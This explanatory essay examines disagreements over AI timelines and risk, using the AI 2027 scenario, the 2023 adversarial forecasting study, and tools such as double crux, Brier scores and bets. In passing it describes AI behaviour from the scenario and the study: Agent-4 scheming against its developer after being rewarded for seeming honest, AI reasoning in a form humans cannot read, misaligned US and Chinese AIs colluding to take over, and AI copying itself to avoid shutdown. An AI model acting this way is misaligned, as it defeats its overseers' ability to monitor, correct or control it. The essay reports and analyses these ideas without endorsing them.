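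If conditional risk varies with the date, the formula needs a separate product for each period. Suppose a third invented forecaster, Cara, thinks superintelligence arriving by 2027 would be three times as dangerous as superintelligence arriving after 2035. She then reads METR's report on Anthropic and moves her timeline forward.

| Arrival | Conditional risk | Chance of arrival, before the report | Chance of arrival, after the report |
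|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| 2028–2035 | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 2036–2060 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Risk by 2060 | | 17% | 20% |

She still thinks ASI is 90% likely by 2060, and she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous it would be at any given date. Her estimate of the overall risk rises by three points because more of the probability now falls in the dangerous years. The date therefore affects the risk, but only modestly, even with a threefold difference in conditional risk. Halving all three conditional risks would lower her total by ten points.

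The worried participants in the 2023 study disagreed about whether shorter timelines imply higher risk. They considered how their views would change if METR found by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. One would raise their estimate of the risk from 35% to 45% because timelines would be shorter. Another would worry a little less, because the finding would show that people were testing AI well enough to catch such abilities. A third expected both a better policy response and shorter timelines, and didn't know which would matter more.

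### Whether the dispute is still about timelines

METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the disagreement about danger is "secretly still mostly about timelines". In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she recalls that a decade ago people argued over whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. Now even many people who aren't very worried expect something they call AGI within ten years. She suspects they still expect AI to take a very long time to transform the real world.

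Cotra makes the disagreement concrete by asking how fast physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, would advance if AI could do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers from mid-2028. She measures progress by how many years it would have taken at the old human pace. In a fast takeoff, AI first improves itself for some months while little changes outside the AI companies. It then produces, within months or even days, technologies that would have taken people centuries. In what she calls a slow takeoff, AI also has to automate the factories and equipment that produce more AI, and the world becomes unrecognizable within years. She thinks most sceptics expect no takeoff at all. In their view, AI might speed research up modestly or only keep it from slowing down.

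This would explain why people who give similar dates for AGI want such different policies. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could impose its will on the others. If AI can quickly invent a plague and the machines it needs to survive without people, it could cause human extinction. If a slowdown would give people a year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before they face that of 2200, it seems well worth having. These conclusions don't follow if AI only adds half a percentage point to economic growth.

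People do hold views this far apart. Second Thoughts contrasts two statements from 2023. Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 an AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would raise annual American economic growth by a quarter to half a percentage point.

The 2023 study gives Cotra's claim some support. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The sceptics' median answer was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still require people,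 that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

The claim also explains why the groups came closer when they considered a longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average life satisfaction falling below four out of ten.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Worried group |
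|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the broader harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of the broader harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Extending the forecast period from 2100 to a thousand years cut the gap between the worried group and the sceptics from about 27 points to ten. The worried group expected almost all of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the following centuries. So much of the disagreement about these harms seems to be about timing.

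But the first two rows cover the same period, and the gap between the groups is very different in each. The worried group thought an existential catastrophe about 170 times as likely as the sceptics did, but the broader harms only about five times as likely. The difference between those ratios comes from what counts as a catastrophe. Many sceptics could imagine AI doing terrible damage this century but thought that killing everyone, or nearly everyone, would remain very hard. They also doubted that AI would develop goals that gave it a reason to, and they expected society to respond better to the danger. Ball's argument that AI would rather trade than fight is also about what AI would do, and it would apply however early AI became powerful. Three of the 11 sceptics answered that AI would never displace humans as the main force, which is hard to call a long timeline.

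Whether the dispute is about timelines depends partly on the milestone. Suppose Ana's 5% conditional risk combines a 10% chance that ASI would ever be able to overpower humanity with a 50% chance of catastrophe if it could, and Ben's 60% combines 80% and 75%. If the milestone is AI that could overpower humanity, Ana puts the chance of reaching it by 2060 at 9.5% and Ben puts it at 64%. Their beliefs and overall risks (about 5% and 48%) haven't changed, but now they disagree mainly about when such AI will arrive and much less about what happens afterwards. Cotra's later milestone likewise moves the disagreement from the second factor of the formula to the first.

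The study also contains a more direct test of her claim. If people mostly disagree about when AI will transform the world, they should disagree less once they learn that it will do so soon. Participants forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15%, several times its usual rate, in any year before 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the worried group and 2% among the sceptics, and every member of the worried group gave such growth a higher chance than any sceptic did. This gap fits Cotra's claim well.

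Ten participants thought such growth would raise existential risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Six of the 11 people in the worried group thought it would lower the risk. Some participants reasoned that an economy can grow that fast only if people have learned to control very powerful AI, while others thought that such useful AI would soon become dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues found that learning whether such growth will happen would, on average, leave a typical pair of opponents further apart. The fastest takeoff that Cotra describes, with centuries of progress in a few months, is much faster than growth of 15% a year, so people might agree more about its danger.

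## What the forecasters said and what is attributed to them

Some people believe only part of the scenario that made the 2027 date famous, though readers often assume that anyone who takes the date seriously also believes the rest, including the arms race with China and human extinction. Sergey, in *LessDoom*, broadly agreed with the scenario's dates but disputed its two endings. MIRI, in its response, called the race ending the only realistic one and said the happier ending relied on "wildly optimistic miracles".

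### Forecast, story or recommendation

The scenario's central claim is that AI will automate AI research during 2027. This was a forecast, though only of the most likely year.

Superintelligence in December 2027 was also a forecast, but a much less certain one. Over about a year, the scenario's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this pace roughly their median guess and think it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so the same progress could take from ten weeks to five years. They also warn that their forecast is much less well grounded after the end of 2026, because up to then they could mostly extend straight lines on graphs.

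The next claim is that the AI will be misaligned, meaning that its goals will differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. In the scenario, training rewards AI for succeeding at tasks and for seeming honest, even when it isn't. By September 2027, Agent-4, the leading company's newest model, is willing to scheme against the company. The forecasters did expect misalignment, but they had less support for it than for the dates. Lifland told AXRP that misalignment was the team's median view when they started and that he is "generally confused" about how likely alignment is to go well. The team listed the goals an AI might develop but built no numerical model of alignment like their model of takeoff.

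Agent-4's particular goals are a story choice. Lifland recalled giving them a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, and said any specific guess would have been unlikely to be right. The plot depends more on the choice to have the AI reason, from the spring of 2027, in a form that people can't read. The authors say that if the AIs that first automate research still reason mostly in honest, readable English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". So someone could accept every date in the scenario and still expect developers to catch the misalignment.

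The race between the United States and China is partly forecast and partly story. Lifland said the authors tried to write what they thought most likely about the broad role of governments, and Alexander's launch post predicts an arms race in which both countries cut corners on safety. But the Chinese theft of an AI model in February 2027 is one specific way this could happen. The scenario also puts a single American company well ahead of its rivals, mainly because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the authors started writing in early 2024. The companies looked closer together by the time the scenario was published, but changing this would have meant rewriting much of the story. The lead may matter for the ending, because Agent-4's successors gain power by first running one company and then advising the government that relies on it. This might be harder with three equally capable companies, although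 Lifland wasn't sure.

The story includes some dramatic events because something dramatic will probably happen, even if no particular event is likely. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any single month is that it won't happen, so a scenario that always followed the best guess would never include it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in five years is 84%. Lifland thinks the scenario probably had too few surprises, but he admits that adding more would have given critics more to attack.

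AI takeover happens only in the race ending, which the authors considered more likely than the slowdown ending. Humans lose control around the end of 2027. The AIs wait until 2030, when robots and factories can keep them running without people, and then kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. The weapon is a story detail, and extinction is a separate claim from takeover. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. He said many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. According to the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo expects takeover and extinction by default and gives humanity roughly a 25–30% chance of the better future he hopes for.

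Neither ending is a recommendation. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they don't endorse many of the actions in either one, and that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. In a footnote, which a commenter quotes in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, they add, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Even so, the host of Lawfare's podcast, joking with Kokotajlo, referred to his "policy ideas" in *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo replied that it was a "scenario forecast".

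The AI Futures Project published its recommendations separately, in a 2025 post called *Early US policy priorities for AGI* and a longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In the plan, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it "a wish list" and says it isn't another prediction. The 2040 date is therefore part of a recommendation, and it is a mistake to quote it as the group's latest forecast for superintelligence.

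### Multiplying the claims

The table shows the chance of the whole story for someone with these invented views. The middle column gives the probability of each step if all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research in 2027 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Superintelligence follows soon after | 0.6 | 30% |
| The superintelligence is misaligned | 0.5 | 15% |
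| It takes over | 0.5 | 7.5% |

This person thinks automated research in 2027 is as likely as not but gives the full story only about a 1 in 13 chance. If they also required the misaligned AI to have exactly Agent-4's goals, and gave that a 15% chance, the total would fall to about 1%.

When the scenario came out, Marcus wrote that there was "probably some very small probability" of the future going exactly as it describes. He was right, and the scenario's authors would agree. But any story this detailed is very unlikely to come true exactly, including a sceptical one, so his point is a weak argument against the first step.

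If someone proved that a misaligned superintelligence could never take over, the last figure would become zero, and so would the chance of the full scenario. The chance of automated research in 2027 would still be 50%.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepts the scenario's very fast technology for the sake of argument but questions whether it would leave people defenceless. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters that would protect people from a biological weapon. This seems right if the second-strongest AI is on our side. In the race ending it isn't, because the Chinese AI is also misaligned and makes a deal with the American one. So his argument depends partly on the third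 step as well as the fourth, but not on the date.

A missed date, in turn, does little to refute the later steps. Suppose the same person thinks superintelligence is 90% likely to arrive eventually, and keeps the two figures of 0.5 for misalignment and takeover whenever it arrives. They then put the overall chance of takeover at 22.5%, three times the chance of the full 2027 story. If 2027 passes without automated research, they might lower the 90% to 85%. The 2027 story is now impossible, but their estimate of the chance of takeover has only fallen to about 21%. (It would fall further if they thought an early arrival was especially dangerous.)

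### The postponed end of the world

Some press reports conflated all these claims. Ekko Noticias' *El ex empleado de OpenAI ha reprogramado el fin del mundo* said that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, and that he and his colleagues were now backing away from their predictions. The scenario's chapter for April 2027 describes a safety team testing whether a model called Agent-3 is honest. Nobody dies in it, and superintelligence is still eight months away. The outlet may have taken the month from the scenario's publication date, April 2025.

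Several headlines in January 2026 reported a delay in AI's destruction of humanity. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo as a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the timeline for "Humanity's End". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of the Guardian's story, began by reporting that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The actual news, given in the rest of that sentence, was that he expected AI to take longer to code autonomously.

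The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, also following the Guardian, reported that the new forecast no longer included an estimate of when AI might destroy humanity. But the numerical forecasts of timelines and takeoff that accompanied the original scenario had also stopped at superintelligence, and only the scenario's story gave a date for extinction. Antena 3 was more careful elsewhere, explaining that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate, that other team members had later dates in mind, and that AI kills everyone in only one of the possible endings.

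Marcus made a similar mistake when he announced that the scenario had "officially been postponed". He said that in it AGI arrives in 2027 and "in short order kills us all", but the deaths come in 2030, and only in the race ending. He added that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. In November 2025 Kokotajlo had written "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", which puts the chance of AGI by the end of the decade close to even. His median had moved by about two years. By April 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved its dates earlier again.

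Kokotajlo and colleagues corrected the record before the January headlines. On 22 November 2025, they added a note to the scenario's foreword to explain that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. In January, the AI Futures Project published a longer correction that listed articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. According to Inc's headline, an expert had predicted AI "Would End Humanity in 2027". The group objected that such articles implied a confidence in 2027 that it had never had.

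Sympathetic writers can also make the story sound more definite than it was. Rodriguez and Cox write that *AI 2027* ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the slowdown ending, a committee of executives and officials controls the AIs, but Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee keeps that power or gives it up to democratic institutions.

### How far the authors invited the misreading

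The critics' complaint about the title is fair, because it gives one year and no probability. The scenario describes 2027 month by month in the present tense, as if it were a history. Readers who had seen only the title, or a news report about it, had little reason to suspect that all the authors' median forecasts were later than 2027.

Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 for more than two years when he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out. So anyone who thought he considered AGI more likely than not by the end of 2027 was only slightly out of date. Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but far fewer people probably read that subtitle than the scenario's name. In its January correction, the AI Futures Project concedes that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

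The authors also wanted attention. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote a scenario partly because a story feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument, and is easier to read to the end. The scenario got more publicity than they expected, and Vice President J.D. Vance read it. Marcus complains that the podcasts that influence Washington promoted it and wouldn't let him reply. If so, much of the audience never heard a serious objection to the date.

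Lifland agrees that the title made people focus on the date more than the authors had expected. He still thinks the effect was mostly good, because many readers came to believe that superintelligence could arrive quickly, which was roughly the authors' message. A warning can be worth giving about something less than 50% likely, but readers can't tell it from a prediction when the only number on the cover is a year. In the preface to the print edition, Kokotajlo and colleagues claim more cautiously that it is "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, and they admit that "much of this is guesswork". A title based on that claim would have been harder to misread, though probably less memorable.

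The two endings caused a different problem, because most readers will take them as advice to slow down, whatever the disclaimers say. In one, a committee votes to slow down and humanity survives, while in the other it votes to keep racing and nearly everyone dies. The authors added the second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident. Lifland said they tried for a while to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in a few months, but couldn't make one seem realistic. The slowdown ending is therefore a poor basis for a policy, since it shows how things might turn out well with a lot of luck.

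The later note is useful, but people who never return to the foreword won't see it. The group had more control over its own website, where it launched a new forecasting model in December 2025. The page showed results from Lifland's settings by default, with an explanation in the top left corner, but several newspapers still reported these results as Kokotajlo's forecast. The group then made Kokotajlo's settings the default, which will probably prevent more mistakes than the explanation did.

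The authors are partly responsible for readers mistaking 2027 for their median forecast, since they put the year in the title and the medians where few people would see them. They are much less responsible for reports that they had predicted the end of the world in 2027. Reading the story was enough to avoid that error, because the deaths in it happen in 2030.

### Doubting the date without dismissing the danger

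Readers also misattribute views to sceptics. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* summarized Marcus as granting that the scenario raises some valid concerns, but arguing that today's text-based bots lack real understanding and have no wider aims, and that we almost certainly have many years, if not decades, to prepare. The next paragraph began by saying that fears of an AI apocalypse "may indeed be overblown", a view it credited to the journalist Steven Levy. "Indeed" makes it sound as though Marcus had dismissed the danger altogether, but neither of the arguments in the summary is about how dangerous a real superintelligence would be.

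Marcus rejects the prediction that AI will kill everyone, but his doubts about the date don't show that the prediction is wrong. Someone could share all those doubts and still think that superintelligence would probably be a disaster whenever it came. His post on the postponement also blurs the questions of timing and danger. He writes in the subtitle that readers "can rest more easily", but a two-year delay in one forecaster's median suggests only that any disaster would come about two years later.

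## How to state the disagreement so that it can be tested

In 2023 the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio publicly debated Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell over the statement "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Like Marcus's subtitle, the debate mixed up timing and danger. The statement doesn't specify a date or a kind of AI, yet all four argued about when powerful AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it. Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might be 5–20 years away. LeCun thought human-level AI might be just as close but would come from methods other than language models, and Mitchell thought dangerous AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future.

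Part of the disagreement came from an unstated assumption about precautions. LeCun argued that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. These views are compatible. Flying is very safe, but only because airlines and regulators work constantly to prevent crashes. Anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe should therefore state what precautions they are assuming.

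### Policies and moods

The debaters also repeatedly switched from whether the risk exists to what people should do about it. These are separate questions, since someone can think obesity is a serious problem without wanting the government to ration sugar. Mitchell argued that talking about extinction distracts from present problems such as misinformation and bias. But this assumes that the risk is negligible, which was the question under debate. If AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, it would deserve attention even if other causes got less.

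Alongside their real arguments, both sides also appealed to mood. Scott Alexander describes this habit in *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments* (2014). People take a vague concept, such as "Israel", and try to attach as many good or bad associations to it as they can. Whoever succeeds has an advantage in every argument about a specific question, such as a border or a bombing, even if the associations are irrelevant to it.

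A disagreement about "superintelligence by 2027" can become a dispute about labels rather than facts. Alexander points out that people can agree on every fact about Pluto and still disagree about whether it is a planet. Similarly, two people could agree on every probability in the AI Futures Project's forecasts and still argue about whether its members are doomers. Alexander recommends sticking to one precise question and keeping it as separate as possible from general feelings about the subject.

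Alexander partly accepts a reader's objection that politics is about groups and people, and that anyone who sticks to narrow questions will therefore lose to those who don't. Associations can also be evidence. For example, a forecaster's past errors are relevant to their next forecast, though unpleasant people's agreement with that forecast is not.

### Rewriting "2027 is doomer nonsense"

"2027 is doomer nonsense" gives a date, but "doomer" could refer to danger or to the people who fear it, and "nonsense" could mean any low probability. A sceptic could replace it with the four statements on the left below. The matching statements on the right are for someone who finds 2027 plausible but thinks the risk is low. All the numbers are invented.

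| | The sceptic | The person who finds 2027 plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Date | ASI has a 1% chance of existing before 2028. | ASI has a 20% chance of existing before 2028. |
| Earlier milestone | If no leading company stops training for more than three months, an SAR has a 5% chance of existing before 2028. | On the same condition, an SAR has a 50% chance of existing before 2028. |
| Danger | If anyone ever builds ASI, there is a 3% chance that it will kill most people or permanently take control from them. | If anyone ever builds ASI, the chance of that is 3%. |
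| Policy | A one-year pause in 2027 would lower the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. I would support it if the reduction were at least one point. | A one-year pause would lower it by 0.5 points. I would also want at least one point. |

These two people disagree strongly about when superintelligence will arrive but agree about the danger. Both oppose the pause, and "doomer" isn't a useful description of either.

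The policy statement has a factual part, which is how much a pause would help, and a value part, which is how large a reduction would justify the delay. If the second person required only 0.3 points, they would support the pause without changing any of their beliefs about AI. Evidence about AI progress would therefore resolve the disagreement only if it changed one of their estimates of how much a pause would help.

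The second row defines exactly what counts as a slowdown. Without that definition, a forecaster could blame a missed date on something as brief as OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026. The two people also need a judge, because a company might not announce that it had an SAR.

Percentages make a disagreement easier to test because people mean different things by words like "likely". *Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in a Center for Applied Rationality handbook, retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, and he then found that they had meant anything from 20% to 80%. Lifland and his co-authors called an SAR in 2027 "likely", so their readers also have to guess at a number. A number doesn't make a belief well founded, though, since someone who has never thought about the question can say 1%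 as easily as an expert can.

### Restating the other side

People often attack a position that nobody holds, such as the prediction that the world would end in April 2027. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test on Econlib of whether people understand a view they reject. In his "ideological Turing test", they try to pass as supporters of that view, much as a computer in Alan Turing's original test tries to pass as human in conversation.

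Caplan was answering Paul Krugman, who had claimed that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed that he join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

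For the 2027 forecast, a sceptic would have to write a case for the date that the AI Futures Project's supporters couldn't distinguish from their own. It would need to explain that 2027 was the forecasters' most likely year, not their median. A believer imitating Marcus would need to mention his support for hybrid systems and not have him claim that AI will never be dangerous. In an ordinary conversation, it is enough to restate the other person's view and ask what you got wrong.

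Doing well on the test isn't quite the same as understanding. *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes its libertarian author's attempt to imitate liberal arguments. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded, which he blamed partly on their knowing he was a libertarian and partly on his using little aggressive rhetoric. So someone could fail for getting the tone wrong, or pass by repeating phrases they don't understand. People with minority views may also have an advantage, because they often hear the majority's arguments.

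Caplan also thought that if someone can explain a position correctly and still reject it, the position is less likely to be true. This rule doesn't help much with AI risk, because both groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could summarize each other's arguments and still rejected them. The rule would therefore count against both positions.

### Finding a question that could change both minds

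Once two people understand each other, they can look for what Sabien calls a double crux. If they disagree about statement A, a double crux is another statement, B, which they also disagree about and which could change either person's mind about A. They start by defining the disagreement precisely, which may just mean noting that one gives A a 60% probability and the other 90%. Each then lists the beliefs their view depends on, and they compare lists. When they find a candidate for B, each imagines learning whether it is true and checks whether their view of A would change.

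Sabien considers the exercise a success when both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the facts. In his example, they agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't. They can then look for evidence on whether uniforms prevent bullying.

The two people in the table might try a question about OpenAI's agents, which completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026. Will that figure reach 70% by June 2027? Suppose the sceptic gives this a 25% chance and the other person gives it 50%. They write down in advance how each answer would change their estimates for an SAR before 2028:

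| | Now | If the agents reach 70% | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sceptic | 5% | 11% | 3% |
| The person who finds 2027 plausible | 50% | 70% | 30% |

Each person's present estimate has to equal the average of the two estimates they would give, one for each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For the sceptic, that is 0.25 × 11% + 0.75 × 3%, or 5%. If someone's present estimate doesn't match this average, they either haven't thought through what they expect or are planning to ignore one of the answers.

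In this example the question is a crux for only one of them, so they should keep looking. A good result for the agents would move the sceptic by just six points and widen the gap from 45 points to 59. Perhaps the sceptic mainly doubts that AI can have important research ideas, and would move to 40% if the researchers behind OpenAI's next major model credited agents with most of the model's central ideas. To be consistent, the sceptic must think the chance of this is at most one in eight, because 0.125 × 40% already equals the sceptic's current forecast of 5%.

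Sabien describes the method as preliminary and says it hasn't been formally studied. It also works badly if neither person knows the subject. One reader described rationalists who used it to argue about whether a surgeon was operating correctly. None of them knew any medicine, and they searched their own beliefs for a crux instead of consulting a textbook. Some beliefs have no crux. A person whose 5% estimate depends on ten weak arguments might lose any one of them and barely change the estimate. Two people may also trace their dispute to what counts as evidence, for example if one trusts a trend line and the other won't accept a forecast without a tested theory.

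### Scoring a forecast

When the date comes, the two can compare their forecasts using the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 and for which lower is better. Each score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
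| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 30% likely. If they say 30%, they expect an average score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21, where lower is better. They expect 0.30 if they say 0% and 0.25 if they say 50%, so they do best by giving their real belief. If the score were the unsquared error, they would expect 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%, so they would do best by claiming to be certain that the event won't happen.

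A single score can't show who reasoned better. Suppose the evidence justified a 40% chance, and one forecaster said 10% while another said 50%. The 50% forecast was closer, and over many such questions it would average a Brier score of 0.25 against 0.33, where lower is better. But on any one question, there is a 60% chance that the event doesn't happen and the 10% forecaster scores better. The better forecaster would need about 65 independent questions like this to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

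Forecasts about superintelligence don't supply 65 independent questions. If AI research accelerates sharply, the people who expected this will probably win on time horizons, company revenue and the SAR all at once. The scores also depend on the questions. (Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65% for their own scenario was a measure of pace, not a Brier score.)

The best approach is probably to score both sides on many questions with early deadlines, including some on which they expect different things for different reasons. If 2027 ends without ASI, the sceptic in the earlier example will beat the 20% forecaster on the date question, with a score of 0.0001 against 0.04. But if the 20% forecaster has done much better on 30 other questions, it would be silly to ignore those results.

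### Betting on it

A bet gives people a reason to state their terms carefully. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues invited sceptics to bet against them. Diego Basch bet them $100 at even odds that AI wouldn't reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, and they named a judge. In another bet, they win $800 if their scenario proves at least as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast and lose $100 if it doesn't. They complained that most of the bets offered came down to whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027–2028. They wanted more conditional bets about what would follow if one did.

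The odds of a bet determine what we can infer from it about each side's beliefs. A person who would win W if an event happens and lose L if it doesn't should accept only if they think its probability is above L/(W + L). In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed on a list of ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. On financial grounds alone, Brundage needed to think success was more than 91% likely. Marcus only needed to think it was less than 91% likely, so he could have accepted the bet with any view from deep scepticism to a fairly strong belief that AI would succeed.

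Refusing a bet at 3-to-1 odds doesn't show that someone who gives AGI by 2027 a 25% chance is insincere, though people sometimes misuse this arithmetic to make that accusation. At those odds the forecaster would break even on average, so they have no financial reason to bet.

Bets on measurable progress have sometimes produced quick answers. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet on named benchmarks because they thought a claim about dangerous AI arriving within three to seven years was overstated. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. Their loss showed that AI had progressed faster than they expected, but it did not show that AI had become dangerous.

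A bet on wider effects has the opposite problem, because other things can cause those effects. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) describes a bet on whether American unemployment will average more than 8% in 2027. If it does, Vasco Grilo donates $2,000 to a cause that Manheim picks, and otherwise Manheim donates $1,000 to one that Grilo picks. Manheim could win because of a financial crisis, even if AI had no effect on unemployment. Superintelligence could also arrive in December 2027, too late to affect the average much.

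Bets for money work especially badly when one side expects an upheaval. Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they're right, and someone who bets that it will make everybody rich may not value the winnings much. One solution is to pay that side first. In 2024 Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Greg Colbourn supports that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. Under the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn or his heirs must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if any of them are still alive.

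This is close to a loan. Doubling the money in three years and eight months amounts to an interest rate of about 21% a year above inflation. Commenters objected that Colbourn could have borrowed at a lower rate, spent the money before the end of the world, and owed less if the world didn't end. Colbourn replied that he mainly wanted to show publicly how worried he was, and that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income.

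Grilo estimated the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, so his main uncertainty was whether Colbourn would pay. He calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the money. Colbourn could have guaranteed payment by setting aside enough to cover it, but that would have left him less to spend during the period when he thought spending could still help. The bet is therefore evidence that both men were serious, but readers can infer little from it about their exact probabilities.

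In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (kokotajlod, 2020), Kokotajlo suggested paying someone with longer timelines immediately in return for a promise to publicly admit he had been right, and give him a platform, if they later moved a long way towards his view. Alternatively, he would pay them to discuss timelines with him for two hours. Neither arrangement depends on collecting money after an upheaval, but a public admission would be worth little if it came too late to change anything.

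Financial markets provide a much larger version of the same test. In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would be high. People who expect to die or to become rich have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. But inflation-adjusted 30- to 50-year rates were low at the time, so either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong. Rates would rise whether investors expected AI to be safe or catastrophic, so a high rate wouldn't settle any dispute about danger.

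### Whether the date deserves so much argument

Some campaigners for a pause think people spend far too much time on timelines. They say the risk has been too high and too close for years, so the necessary action is already clear and is the same whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2032. They add that a plan that changes with every new model was probably too fragile to begin with. They have also seen people abandon good projects that would have had most of their effect in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. Arguing over the exact year can also give politicians an excuse to wait until the experts agree.

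The main reply is that narrower estimates would change decisions. If the most important choices about AI come before January 2029, the Trump administration will make them, and campaigners need to persuade Republicans. A philanthropist who expects AI to transform the world within three years should probably spend money now, while one who expects that to take 20 years might invest it. Technical researchers want to know whether the most dangerous systems will resemble today's, because much of their work may not carry over to systems that are different. Most people outside the field have never heard the arguments for an early date, so a careful forecast may get them to take the danger seriously.

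Both sides seem right about different decisions. Suppose a funder is choosing between a quick project that yields 4 units of benefit whenever superintelligence arrives and a slow one that yields 10 if it arrives after 2030 and nothing otherwise. The slow project is better if the chance of a later arrival is above 40%. Lowering that chance from 80% to 60% doesn't change the decision, but lowering it from 50% to 30% does. Someone who would support a pause even if superintelligence by 2027 were only 2% likely doesn't need to settle whether the chance is 20% or 40%.

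Career advice shows both the value of a date and the danger of relying on one. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Nikola, 2024) drew on workshops with about 50 participants to advise people who shared the author's median of 2027 for AGI. In February 2026, Nikola moved that median to the end of 2029. Someone who had turned down a five-year doctorate in January 2025 because of the 2027 date could have finished it at about the revised date. Ord's advice to plan for a wide range of dates would have helped that person.
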